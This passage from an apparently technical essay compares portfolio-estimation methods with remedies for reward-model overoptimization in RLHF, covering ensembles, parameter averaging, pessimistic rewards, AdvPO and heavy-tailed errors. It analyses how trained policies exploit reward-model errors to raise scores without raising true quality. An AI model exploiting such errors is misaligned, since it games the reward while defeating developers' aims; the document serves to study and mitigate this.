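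and under the second model alone it has

1/(1 + 9e²) = 1.5%.

The mixture gives the disputed response the average of these probabilities, about 23%, and each other response about 8.5%. The disputed response is now nearly three times as likely as any other, although its average score is no higher.

| β | First model's policy | Second model's policy | Mixture | Policy for the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
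| 2 | 15% | 6% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 4% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 1% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 0.2% | 43% | 10% |

The percentages are the probabilities of the disputed response. As β approaches zero, that response's probability in the mixture approaches 50%, which was also the share of Canadian stocks in the extreme portfolio.

If the disputed response is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0, the mixture's expected true reward is 1, the same as the reference policy's, so moving away from the reference policy brings no expected benefit. The outcome is worse if reward models tend to disagree about strange responses that are mostly bad. Michaud and Michaud's defence also applies here, since a developer who scored the mixture with the average reward would see no gain.

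More generally, mixing can't raise the true reward above the policies' average, because the average reward of a mixture is the average of its policies' rewards. Its only benefit is a smaller KL divergence. In the earlier example of choosing the best of sixteen responses, the developer used five reward models with an error correlation of 0.5. Averaging their scores before choosing gave an expected true reward of 1.40. Picking at random from the five models' individual winners would give 1.25, the same as using a single model. Harvey, Liechty and Liechty make the corresponding distinction for portfolios in *Parameter Uncertainty in Asset Allocation*, where they write that resampling "maximizes and then averages instead of maximizing an average".

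### Redrawing the human comparisons

Resampling could still be useful for producing several reward models whose scores the developer then averages. Both Frahm and Wolf describe Michaud's method as a case of bagging, a statistical technique that fits a model to many redrawn datasets and averages the predictions. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) applied bagging to reward models for summaries. For each reward model, they randomly gave every human comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so each model learned from about half of the data. The models also started from different random values in the last layer.

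To measure errors exactly, they treated the predictions of a reward model trained on all the comparisons as the true rewards, and trained the ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. If resampling captured the uncertainty well, the models would disagree most where their average was most wrong. But the rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with 3 models and at most 0.36 with 42. The correlation seemed slightly higher when they redrew the comparisons than when they changed only the starting values, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

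Gleave and Irving also used disagreement among reward models to choose which comparisons people should label next. After 4,096 labels, the resulting models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too alike because they all came from one pretrained language model. This fits what Eisenstein and colleagues later found, that comparing reward models exposes more of their errors when the models have different pretraining than when they share it.

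The study covered only summaries and didn't train policies against the ensembles, so it doesn't show how much bagging would reduce overoptimization. But Scherer's objection about inherited errors applies to any attempt to use bagging this way. Resampling the comparisons reveals errors that depend on which comparisons the developer happened to collect, but not errors from a bias that runs through all of them.

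### Averaging parameters

Running many reward models takes a lot of memory and compute. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that storing ten separate models, each based on a language model with 2 billion parameters, takes about 90 gigabytes. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid most of this overhead by combining the models into one. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, then average each parameter (a number that training adjusts) across them.

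Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces nonsense. According to *WARM*, it works here because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model remain "linearly mode connected", meaning that models whose parameters lie on the straight line between theirs also perform well. When the fine-tuned parameters are close together, the averaged model's score is close to the average of the separate scores, because a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. By this argument, parameter averaging approximates an ordinary ensemble while running only one model, and it gives no bonus for disagreement.

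Ramé and colleagues report that, on a summarization task, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. This is a large improvement, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of averaging parameters from the benefit of having several models. Averaging parameters also requires the models to share pretraining, which rules out the more varied ensembles that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

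Developers can also average the parameters of policies. *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trains one policy for each reward and then takes a weighted average of the policies' parameters. If the policies are close together, this roughly averages their log-probabilities. By the derivation above, the result should then resemble a policy trained on the composite reward with the same weights. A developer could therefore try many sets of weights without retraining, but would still be choosing among them with imperfect scores. Ramé and colleagues report that the method works for text, images and simulated movement. *WARP* (2024) instead averages policies to get more reward for a given KL divergence.

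More recent work extends these ideas but not Michaud's. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) applies extrapolation to models that write code. Extrapolation continues along the line through two models' parameters, past one of them, which gives the other a negative weight, much like a short position. *PIRA* (2025) lists ensembles and parameter averaging among the existing remedies for overoptimization, but describes many such methods as too complex to use easily.

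No one appears to have published a test of Michaud's full procedure on reward models. Gleave and Irving redrew the comparisons but trained no policies. *WARM* averages the reward models before training a policy, and *Rewarded soups* averages policies trained for different goals, not policies trained for the same goal on redrawn data. A direct test would compare a mixture of policies trained on redrawn data with a single policy trained on the reward models' average score, at the same KL divergence. According to the derivation, the single policy would do better, and the mixture would produce more of the responses on which the reward models disagree.

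## Does planning for the worst case help?

Worst-case optimization considers a set of plausible values for the unknown quantities and picks the option that does best under the least favourable of them. For an investor, this often amounts to holding more cash. For a language model, it lowers the reward of responses whose scores are uncertain, which raises the true reward mainly when those responses are also worse than the others. Worst-case optimization does not protect against errors that the uncertainty estimate misses.

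### The worst return in a plausible set

Let Ω be the error covariance of the estimated returns μ̂. *Can robust optimization offer improved portfolio performance?* (2019), a study of the Indian market, uses a common choice of plausible set, which contains every μ with

(μ − μ̂)ᵀΩ⁻¹(μ − μ̂) ≤ κ².

The set is an ellipsoid, centred on the estimate and longest in the directions where the estimate is least certain. If the errors are normal and κ² is the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with N degrees of freedom, the set contains the true returns 95% of the time. κ is then about 2.4 for two assets and 6.1 for 25.

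To find the worst return of a portfolio w, write μ as μ̂ + d. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

dᵀw = (Ω^(−1/2)d)ᵀ(Ω^(1/2)w) ≥ −κ√(wᵀΩw),

and d = −κΩw/√(wᵀΩw) reaches this limit. The worst return is therefore

μ̂ᵀw − κ√(wᵀΩw).

The square root is the standard error of the portfolio's estimated return, so the investor lowers each portfolio's estimate by κ standard errors. With a 95% set, there is a 95% chance that every portfolio's true return is at least as high as its lowered estimate. The bound therefore holds for whichever portfolio the optimizer picks after seeing the data. An ordinary confidence interval for one portfolio loses its guarantee when an optimizer chooses that portfolio for its high estimate.

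An investor can maximize the worst-case return minus the usual variance penalty. The investor can also fix the variance and maximize the worst-case return, as *Sparsity Regularized and Robust Mean Variance Portfolio Selection Under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty* (2026) describes.

The plausible set can have other shapes. In their slides *Robust Portfolio Selection*, Iyengar and Goldfarb give each asset its own interval μ̂_i ± h_i, which makes the worst return μ̂ᵀw − Σ h_i|w_i|. If the assets are uncorrelated and the investor can hold cash, this moves each estimated return toward zero by h_i, and the investor takes no position in an asset whose interval includes zero. They also allow for errors in the covariances and show that the resulting problem takes about as much computation as ordinary mean-variance optimization. Their article *Robust portfolio selection problems* (2003) presents the method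 as a systematic defence against errors in the inputs. They guarantee, with the chosen level of confidence, that the portfolio's true Sharpe ratio is at least its worst-case value, but not that the portfolio beats others.

### When is caution the same as investing less?

If the investor estimates expected returns by averaging T months of data, then Ω = Σ/T and the penalty is κσ/√T, where σ is the portfolio's volatility. The derivative of this penalty is (κ/√T)·Σw/σ, which points in the same direction as γΣw, the derivative of the variance penalty. The cautious investor therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary one whose risk aversion has risen from γ to

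γ + κ/(σ√T).

For an investor who can hold cash, this multiplies every position by

1 − κ/(θ̂√T),

where θ̂ is the estimated Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio. If the factor is negative, the investor holds only cash. Kan and Zhou give a rule of this form, with κ adjusted because Σ is also an estimate, and attribute it to Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*. In the earlier example with 25 assets, 60 months of data and a known Σ, a 95% set would keep the investor in cash about 90% of the time. That is a sensible result, because the plug-in portfolio did much worse than cash.

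An investor who can't hold cash moves toward the portfolio with the lowest variance instead. This follows from the same derivative and has the same effect as shrinking all the estimated returns toward a common value. With the two nearly identical assets, which have a correlation of 0.9 and estimated returns of 9% and 8%, an ordinary investor with γ = 3 would put 92% in the first. Planning for the worst case with five years of data and a 95% set raises the effective risk aversion to 8.6, which lowers that share to 65%.

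Worst-case planning differs from both of these when some estimates are less certain than others for reasons unrelated to volatility, such as an asset's short history. Then Ω is not proportional to Σ, and the penalty changes the mix of risky assets. In the earlier example with boxes of coins, a label of 60 that may be off by 20 has a worst case of 40, so the cautious choice is the box whose label of 50 is exact.

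### How do cautious portfolios perform?

Kan and Zhou simulated the Garlappi rule with ten assets, γ = 3 and a 99% confidence level. They compared it with the plug-in portfolio and with their own shrinkage rule, which multiplies all positions by an estimate of the best factor. The table gives average true utility in percent per month.

| Months of data | Plug-in | Worst case | Estimated shrinkage |
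|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −5.122 | −0.001 | −0.185 |
| 120 | −1.531 | 0.004 | −0.007 |
| 240 | −0.411 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| 480 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.194 |

An investor with perfect knowledge would get a utility of 0.419. With 60 months of data, the worst-case rule did better than every other rule an investor could actually use, but it did so because it held almost nothing except cash, which has a utility of zero. With 240 months, its gain was about an eighth of the gain from shrinkage. Kan and Zhou note that the rule's designers weren't trying to maximize average utility, so this result doesn't show that the rule fails at its intended purpose.

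Results on market data are more favourable. Garlappi and colleagues report that their portfolios were more stable over time than classical and Bayesian ones, and had higher Sharpe ratios on later data. Georgantas (2018), in *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection*, tested worst-case versions of several models on US data from 2005 to 2016, which included the financial crisis. The worst-case versions beat the standard ones on most measures, although Georgantas found that earlier tests by other researchers had reached no settled conclusion.

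### An adversary for reward models

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply worst-case planning to rewards. They replace the single score of a response with a distribution p of rewards it might deserve, such as the scores of several reward models. An imaginary adversary may swap p for a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

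min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

To solve this, let Q* be p reweighted by exp(−r/β), so that low rewards become more likely. For any Q, the total equals

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and the effective reward is

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Three familiar ways of combining reward models are limits or approximations of this formula:

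- When β is very large, changing p costs the adversary too much, and the effective reward is the average score.
- When β is close to zero, the adversary can do anything, and the effective reward is the lowest score.
- When p is normal, the effective reward is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

The last of these has the form of the investor's objective, with 1/β in place of γ. For other distributions, it is an approximation that uses only the mean and variance. Coste and colleagues had used all three rules in their ensemble experiments, with the weight on the variance as a separate setting to tune. The formula gives a default value for that weight. Hahami and colleagues use one β for both the adversary and the KL penalty on the policy, but they say the two need not be equal. They did not test any of this in training.

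Reversing the formula's signs gives β log E[exp(r/β)], which rewards uncertainty. For normal scores, the bonus is the variance divided by 2β, the same bonus that a mixture of separately trained policies gave disputed responses. In the exact solution for the trained policy, averaging the reward models' scores multiplies a response's probability by the geometric mean of the factors exp(r̂_j/β). The reversed formula uses their arithmetic mean, as does a mixture of policies if the constants Z_j are equal. The pessimistic rule uses their harmonic mean, which is the lowest of the three unless the scores agree.

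In the earlier example with ten responses, the disputed response has scores of 2 and 0, while the others have 1. At β = 0.5, the disputed response's effective reward is

−0.5 · log[(e⁻⁴ + e⁰)/2] = 0.34,

and its probability falls from 10% to 2.9%. The mixture of policies had raised it to 23%. The table gives the disputed response's probability under each rule.

| β | Average score | Exact pessimistic rule | Lowest score | Variance penalty |
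|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9.0% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.004% |

At β = 0.25, the variance penalty gives the disputed response an effective reward of −1, although neither model scored it below 0. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. They estimate the variance by dividing by J − 1, which gives 2 instead of the table's 1, so the effective reward is already −1 at β = 0.5.

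### What does the penalty achieve?

The effect of the variance penalty on the true reward is easiest to see when some responses have noisier scores than others. The following calculation is a derivation, not a published finding. Suppose that true rewards are normal with variance V_r, and that errors are normal and independent of them, with a variance s² that differs between groups of responses. Without a penalty, the exact solution multiplies a group's total probability by a factor proportional to

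exp(s²/2β²).

Training therefore moves probability toward the noisier responses even if they are no better. Subtracting s²/2β from each reward multiplies the group's probability by exp(−s²/2β²), which cancels this shift exactly.

Let V_r = 1 and β = 1, and suppose half of the responses have no error and the other half have an error variance of 2. Each table cell gives the value without the penalty, then with it.

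| True quality of the noisy responses | Their share of the trained policy | True gain | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 73% → 50% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.34 → 1.00 |
| One point worse on average | 50% → 27% | 1.00 → 1.23 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| One point better on average | 88% → 73% | 1.38 → 1.23 | 1.71 → 1.34 |

When the noisy responses are as good as the rest, the penalty reduces KL divergence but adds no true reward. When they are worse, it raises the true reward. The strange responses that emerge in training are plausibly worse, since reward models are likely to be uncertain about them and to score them too high. When the noisy responses are better, the penalty lowers the true gain.

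If all errors have the same variance, as in the running example, where the harmlessness model is equally noisy for all responses, the penalty lowers every reward equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Pessimism can't correct such a reward model, but shrinkage can, by giving it less weight.

The two remedies also adjust low scores differently. Suppose true rewards average 0 with V_r = 1, and a response has V_e = 1. Shrinkage turns a score of 2 into 1 and a score of −2 into −1. At β = 0.5, the variance penalty turns the same two scores into 1 and −3. The pessimistic score therefore equals the best forecast for the high score, but not for the low one. The difference matters little if training rarely produces low-scoring responses.

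### One penalty for each response, or one for the whole policy?

An investor's worst-case penalty applies to the whole portfolio, so errors in different assets partly cancel. Hahami and colleagues' adversary penalizes each response separately, as if every response could have its worst-case error at once. Suppose a policy spreads its probability evenly over 100 responses, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1. Penalizing each response by κ standard deviations lowers the policy's average reward by κ. If the errors are independent, that average has a standard error of 0.1, so penalizing the policy as a whole by κ standard errors lowers it by κ/10. If the errors are all identical, both penalties equal κ.

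The whole-policy penalty can't exceed the average of the separate penalties at the same κ, just as a portfolio's volatility can't exceed the average volatility of its assets when all weights are positive. But a guarantee for every possible policy needs a large κ. If the errors are independent, the required κ grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible responses, which is astronomical for language. A useful guarantee therefore requires the assumption that the errors have a simpler structure.

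Zhang, Ton and colleagues found such a structure in the reward model's last layer (*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, 2024). A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of these numbers. Zhang and colleagues assume that the embeddings are reliable and that the error lies in the weights. A response's score is then uncertain if its embedding differs from those in the training comparisons. Measuring this uncertainty requires only one reward model and little extra computation.

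Their method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the least favourable last-layer weights in an ellipsoid around the estimated ones. It also scores the policy relative to a set of acceptable reference responses, such as answers written by people. If g is the difference between the average embeddings of the policy's responses and the reference responses, the penalty is

b√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where M summarizes the training comparisons and b is the radius. This is the penalty from robust portfolio choice, with g in place of the portfolio weights and M⁻¹ in place of Ω. The amount subtracted from a single response's reward depends on how far its error moves together with the error of the whole policy. An uncertain response whose error is unrelated to the rest costs little, like a volatile stock that moves independently of a portfolio.

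Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a smaller reward model trained on its labels. The gold reward rose and then fell with PPO but did not fall with AdvPO, which also kept the policy closer to the reference policy. They then trained on human preferences and compared responses in pairs, combining GPT-4's judgments with human labels. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost. Nearly all the rest were ties.

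| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogues, won and lost | Summaries, won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 and 20 | 75 and 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 and 25 | 55 and 39 |
| Same uncertainty estimate, separate penalties | 36 and 24.5 | 67 and 30 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 and 30.5 | 74 and 17 |

AdvPO did better than separate penalties on both tasks, but the third row doesn't isolate the benefit of a whole-policy penalty because AdvPO also used reference responses. The last row shows how much these mattered for summaries. The second row is a better test of pessimism because both methods used reference responses, and AdvPO's advantage there was moderate on both tasks.

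### Variance-aware training

Banerjee and colleagues use uncertainty to control how far the policy may depart from the reference policy. Standard training applies the same penalty to a given change in log probability for every response. Their 2025 method multiplies this penalty by the variance σ² of the response's estimated reward, so the policy can change freely only where the reward is well measured.

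An example with three options illustrates the idea. The worst option has by far the most uncertain estimate, so it sometimes looks best. Over 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, ordinary optimization produced a policy worse than random choice 39% of the time. Taking the variances of the estimates into account reduced this to 0.15%. The example favours the method, because the most uncertain option is also the worst.

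According to the paper, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/βσ²). This can't be quite right, because adding the same amount to every reward would then change the policy whenever variances differ, although the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. Solving their constrained problem directly gives

π_ref · exp((r̂ − λ)/(βσ²) − 1),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If all rewards rise by the same amount, λ rises with them and the policy stays the same.

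In each setting, the experiments compared 80 policies trained with standard PPO to 80 trained with the variance-aware version. GPT-2 learned from an ensemble of ten reward models, and a larger reward model supplied the true reward. For the other two language models, a judge gave each response an interval of plausible scores, and training used a random score from that interval. The next table shows how often the trained policy did worse than the reference policy.

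| Language model | Source of reward | Standard | Variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The variance-aware method hardly changed average true reward. For GPT-2, the average was 0.31 with standard training and 0.34 with the variance-aware method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the method made results more consistent, reducing their variance across policies by a factor of 2.5 to 9.

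The GPT-2 result is the most informative because the true reward came from a separate model. In the tests with judges, the true reward was the midpoint of the judge's own interval, so the only error came from the random draw. Any bias in the judge would have been included in the true reward.

A stronger KL penalty could also explain part of the improvement. The algorithm multiplies the change in log probability by σ² instead of 1, and σ² is 33 for an interval 20 points wide. When the researchers narrowed the judge's scale from 1–100 to 1–10, variance fell by a factor of 1.8 instead of 4.5. They attribute this to smaller differences in uncertainty between responses, but a narrower scale also reduces σ², which weakens the penalty. Comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence would separate these explanations.

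Hahami and colleagues cite two papers that put pessimism into other parts of training. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the reward model itself to be pessimistic, and Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) build pessimism into a preference-based training objective.

### Pessimism without training

Developers can apply the same rules in best-of-n selection by returning the candidate with the highest average score minus λ times the variance. Selection has no KL coefficient to determine λ, but under the earlier normal assumptions we can derive λ from the β at which training would raise the average score as much as selection does. With V_r = V_e = 1, the best of 16 responses scores 2.50 above average, and training raises the average score by 2/β. The two match at β = 0.8, so λ = 1/(2β) is about 0.63. For the best of 100 responses, λ is about 0.89. The penalty should grow with the number of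 responses because a larger search finds more responses with large errors.

The ensemble experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. Pessimistic rules helped with noisy labels in Coste and colleagues' study but didn't clearly beat the plain average in Afrin and Shihab's.

### Can the optimizer exploit the penalty?

A penalty based on estimated uncertainty is itself subject to estimation error. If scores are normally distributed, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from K reward models is √(2/(K − 1)). Hahami and colleagues calculate this as about 71% for five models. It would still be 47% with ten models, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 models.

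Under the same assumptions, about 9% of responses would have an estimated variance less than a quarter of the true variance. An optimizer maximizing effective reward will favour these responses because their penalties are too small. A mean-variance optimizer likewise takes its largest positions in portfolios whose variance the data understate.

The penalty can add more noise than the average score already had. Suppose five reward models have independent errors of variance 1, and β = 0.5. Their average score has an error variance of 0.2. If every response is equally uncertain, the correct penalty is the same for all of them and has no effect. But the estimated penalty varies at random with a variance of 0.5, which raises the total noise from 0.2 to 0.7. The benefit of avoiding uncertain responses has to outweigh this added noise. This is a reason to prefer a plain average when there are few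 reward models and they are similarly uncertain about all responses.

Shared errors are a different problem because they don't show up as disagreement between the models. With five reward models, the expected variance of their scores (dividing by four) equals the error variance of their average only if the errors have a correlation of about 0.44. A penalty based on the variance of the scores is five times too large if the errors are independent, and about nine times too small if their correlation is 0.9. The correlations measured in real reward models are often around 0.5, which is close to 0.44. But optimization moves toward responses unlike the training data, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the models extrapolate in similar ways. If they do, the penalty would be too small when it is needed.

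A last-layer uncertainty estimate like AdvPO's doesn't depend on disagreement between models, so it can flag an unfamiliar response that every reward model overrates. It still misses bias in the human comparisons. If annotators consistently prefer long answers, the training data contain plenty of them, and their estimated uncertainty will be low.

### What does caution cost?

In the ten-response example, the disputed response was on average exactly as good as the others, so avoiding it did not lower the expected true reward. If the two reward models instead give it 2.4 and 0.4 and are equally likely to be right, its expected true reward is 1.4, compared with 1 for each of the others. At β = 0.5, a policy trained on the average score gives the disputed response a probability of 20% and has an expected true reward of 1.08. The exact pessimistic rule lowers that probability to 6% and the expected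 true reward to 1.02. The reference policy's expected true reward is 1.04, so training with the pessimistic rule makes the policy slightly worse on average.

A developer might accept that loss if a true reward of 0.4 meant serious harm. For ordinary differences in quality, it may be better to find out which reward model is right. Hahami and colleagues cite Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who do this by sending cases to a stronger judge when the reward model is uncertain. This method uses the same uncertainty estimate, but a good response that the reward models score differently can still earn a high reward.

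## Where does the comparison with portfolios break down?

The portfolio formulas assume that errors do not depend on what the optimizer does, are unrelated to true values, and shrink as data accumulate. Investors also eventually learn from real returns that a forecast was bad. Any of these conditions can fail for reward models, and each failure weakens some of the remedies from finance.

### Training moves the policy toward new errors

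A small investor can buy any portfolio without changing what the assets will return. The error in a portfolio's estimated return also follows directly from the errors in its assets' estimated returns, so the same error covariance Ω applies however risky the portfolio is. A reward model is usually fitted to people's comparisons of responses from the reference policy, but the trained policy writes different responses, on which the reward model's errors may follow a different pattern.

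Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how much worse the errors can get. The average error under the new policy is the average over the old responses of e · π/π_ref. If the prompts stay the same, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this to

√(1 + χ²) · √(average of e² over the old responses),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old one. The first factor is close to one for small departures. For normally distributed scores and the exact solution for the trained policy, it works out to e^KL, which is 2.7 at a KL divergence of 1 and 20 at a divergence of 3.

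The bound is a worst case, but a simple example reaches it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores 99% of responses correctly but gives the other 1% a score of 1 when they deserve 0. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1. A policy that produces only the misjudged responses has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6. Its average error is 1, which is ten times the original root-mean-square error and the most the bound allows. Best-of-100 selection would find at least one misjudged response 63% of the time.

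Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret compared with the best policy, but that for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions for which regret is high. Similar problems persist under the regularization used to train language models. The example suggests why. If the reward model misjudges only one response in a million, the root-mean-square error falls to 0.001, but a policy can still produce only misjudged responses at a KL divergence of 13.8. The test error needed to guarantee low regret therefore depends on how far the policy can move.

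Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to repair the reward model during training by periodically retraining it on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy was likely to produce. After each retraining, they measured the KL penalty from the current policy. In one set of summarization runs, summaries from ordinary training beat the reference summaries 59.6% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Moving the reference point for the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with three rounds reached 71.7%.

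Reweighting may explain little of that last gain. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights so much that a comparison counted at most 1.4% more even if its responses had become a million times more likely. Retraining the reward model may have helped for other reasons. In their tests, though, weakening the KL penalty in ordinary training wasn't enough to match the method.

A shrinkage factor chosen on the reference policy's responses becomes too large if the error grows on new responses. If V_r = 1 and V_e is 0.25 on the reference policy's responses, the right factor is 0.8, but if V_e rises to 4 on the new responses, the right factor is 0.2. Resampling the old comparisons adds no information about the new responses. Worst-case methods are better suited to this problem, as long as their uncertainty estimates grow on unfamiliar responses.

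The comparison with portfolios works better for large investors. When many funds buy the same stock, they push up its price, which raises its past returns but lowers the returns that later buyers can expect. Estimates based on past returns therefore rise while the true expected return falls, much as in overoptimization. But each purchase makes the stock more expensive to buy, while a policy can exploit the same error in a reward model indefinitely without it becoming any harder.

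### Which errors make the true reward fall?

In the small-departure derivation, independent error leaves the true gain at V_r/β, so the derivation doesn't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Those declines might occur because errors depend on the response's true quality, or because errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

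*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty gives little protection against heavy tails. Suppose a response scores above t with probability 1/t³, and a policy raises this probability to 10/t but otherwise leaves the relative probabilities of responses unchanged. The table, calculated for this example, shows what happens as t grows.

| Threshold t | Responses scoring above t | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Rényi divergence (order 2) |
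|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy can get the same gain from ever rarer and more extreme scores while its KL divergence approaches zero. If the true reward has light tails, such a policy is hardly better than the reference policy, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. For example, if the true reward is normal with V_r = 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise its average by at most 0.2. The proof shows that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that whether training finds one depends on how it proceeds.

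The last column suggests penalizing Rényi divergence of order 2, which equals log(1 + χ²). This divergence rises as the scores become more extreme, so the penalty would discourage this strategy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the reward gain for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In the paper's experiments, this kept estimated and true reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

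Light-tailed errors are much safer if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a true reward with no upper limit grows without limit as β approaches zero. They obtain similar results for a simpler optimizer that accepts any response scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward grows without limit if the errors are light-tailed, but returns to the reference policy's average if their tails are heavy enough.

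Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For one, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring text found only modest scores on extremely improbable sequences. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of about 13. They therefore attribute the declines in earlier experiments to dependence between error and true reward, although they can't rule out heavy tails that a stronger search would find.

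#### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward, but selecting for higher scores can still lower the average true reward. True rewards are standard normal. Responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. The average true reward works out to 0.74 for responses that score above 1, 0.57 for those above 2, and 0.32 for those above 4. It falls because the highest scores come increasingly from mediocre responses with large positive errors.

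The paper gives the limit of this average as zero, but the correct limit is one. Among the responses with noisy scores, those with the very highest scores still tend to be the better ones, so the average eventually recovers. But the example does produce a real decline among the top 2% of responses, which best-of-n selection can easily reach.

A plain correlation between error and true reward isn't enough to produce a peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider jointly normal true rewards and errors with covariance C. As the required score rises, the true reward grows in proportion to it, with slope

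(V_r + C)/(V_r + V_e + 2C).

This slope is positive whenever V_r exceeds V_e, as they assume. Otherwise it can be negative from the start, as in the small-departure derivation, but the true reward does not rise and then fall in either case. They also construct heavy-tailed errors that tend to be large when the true reward is low, and with these errors the true reward falls to its minimum. In an earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished this harmful outcome from one in which further optimization is merely useless.

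*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the corresponding cases for best-of-n selection when true rewards are bounded. With independent normal errors, a larger n always helps. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, the true reward plateaus as n grows, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to that of a random response. But if normal errors have the largest variance at a particular level of quality, best-of-n selects responses of that level once n is large enough, so it can do worse than choosing at random when bad responses have the noisiest scores.

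They then examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 candidate responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were correct at least as often as average. All six failures were in writing code. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked when selecting from 2 candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. With a Starling model, selecting from 32 candidates was 16.5 points worse than choosing at random. Kwa and colleagues had found light-tailed scores for a Starling model of the same size, which fits their view that dependence matters more than heavy tails.

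These failures were rare, but we can learn little from 32 candidates about what a larger search would find. Gui and colleagues prove that errors confined to the top 0.1% of scores have little effect until n approaches 1,000. A curve that rises over the tested values of n may therefore not keep rising at larger ones.

#### What this does to the remedies

Shrinking every score by the same factor cannot remove errors that depend on quality. Pessimism about uncertain scores can help if the worst responses also have the most uncertain scores. For heavy-tailed errors, a developer can cap the scores or use the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models.

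*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail of the scores for each prompt and uses it to choose between optimistic and pessimistic selection. This requires no labels, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a high score comes from quality or error. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores poorly predicted where limiting n would help, although they didn't test this method.

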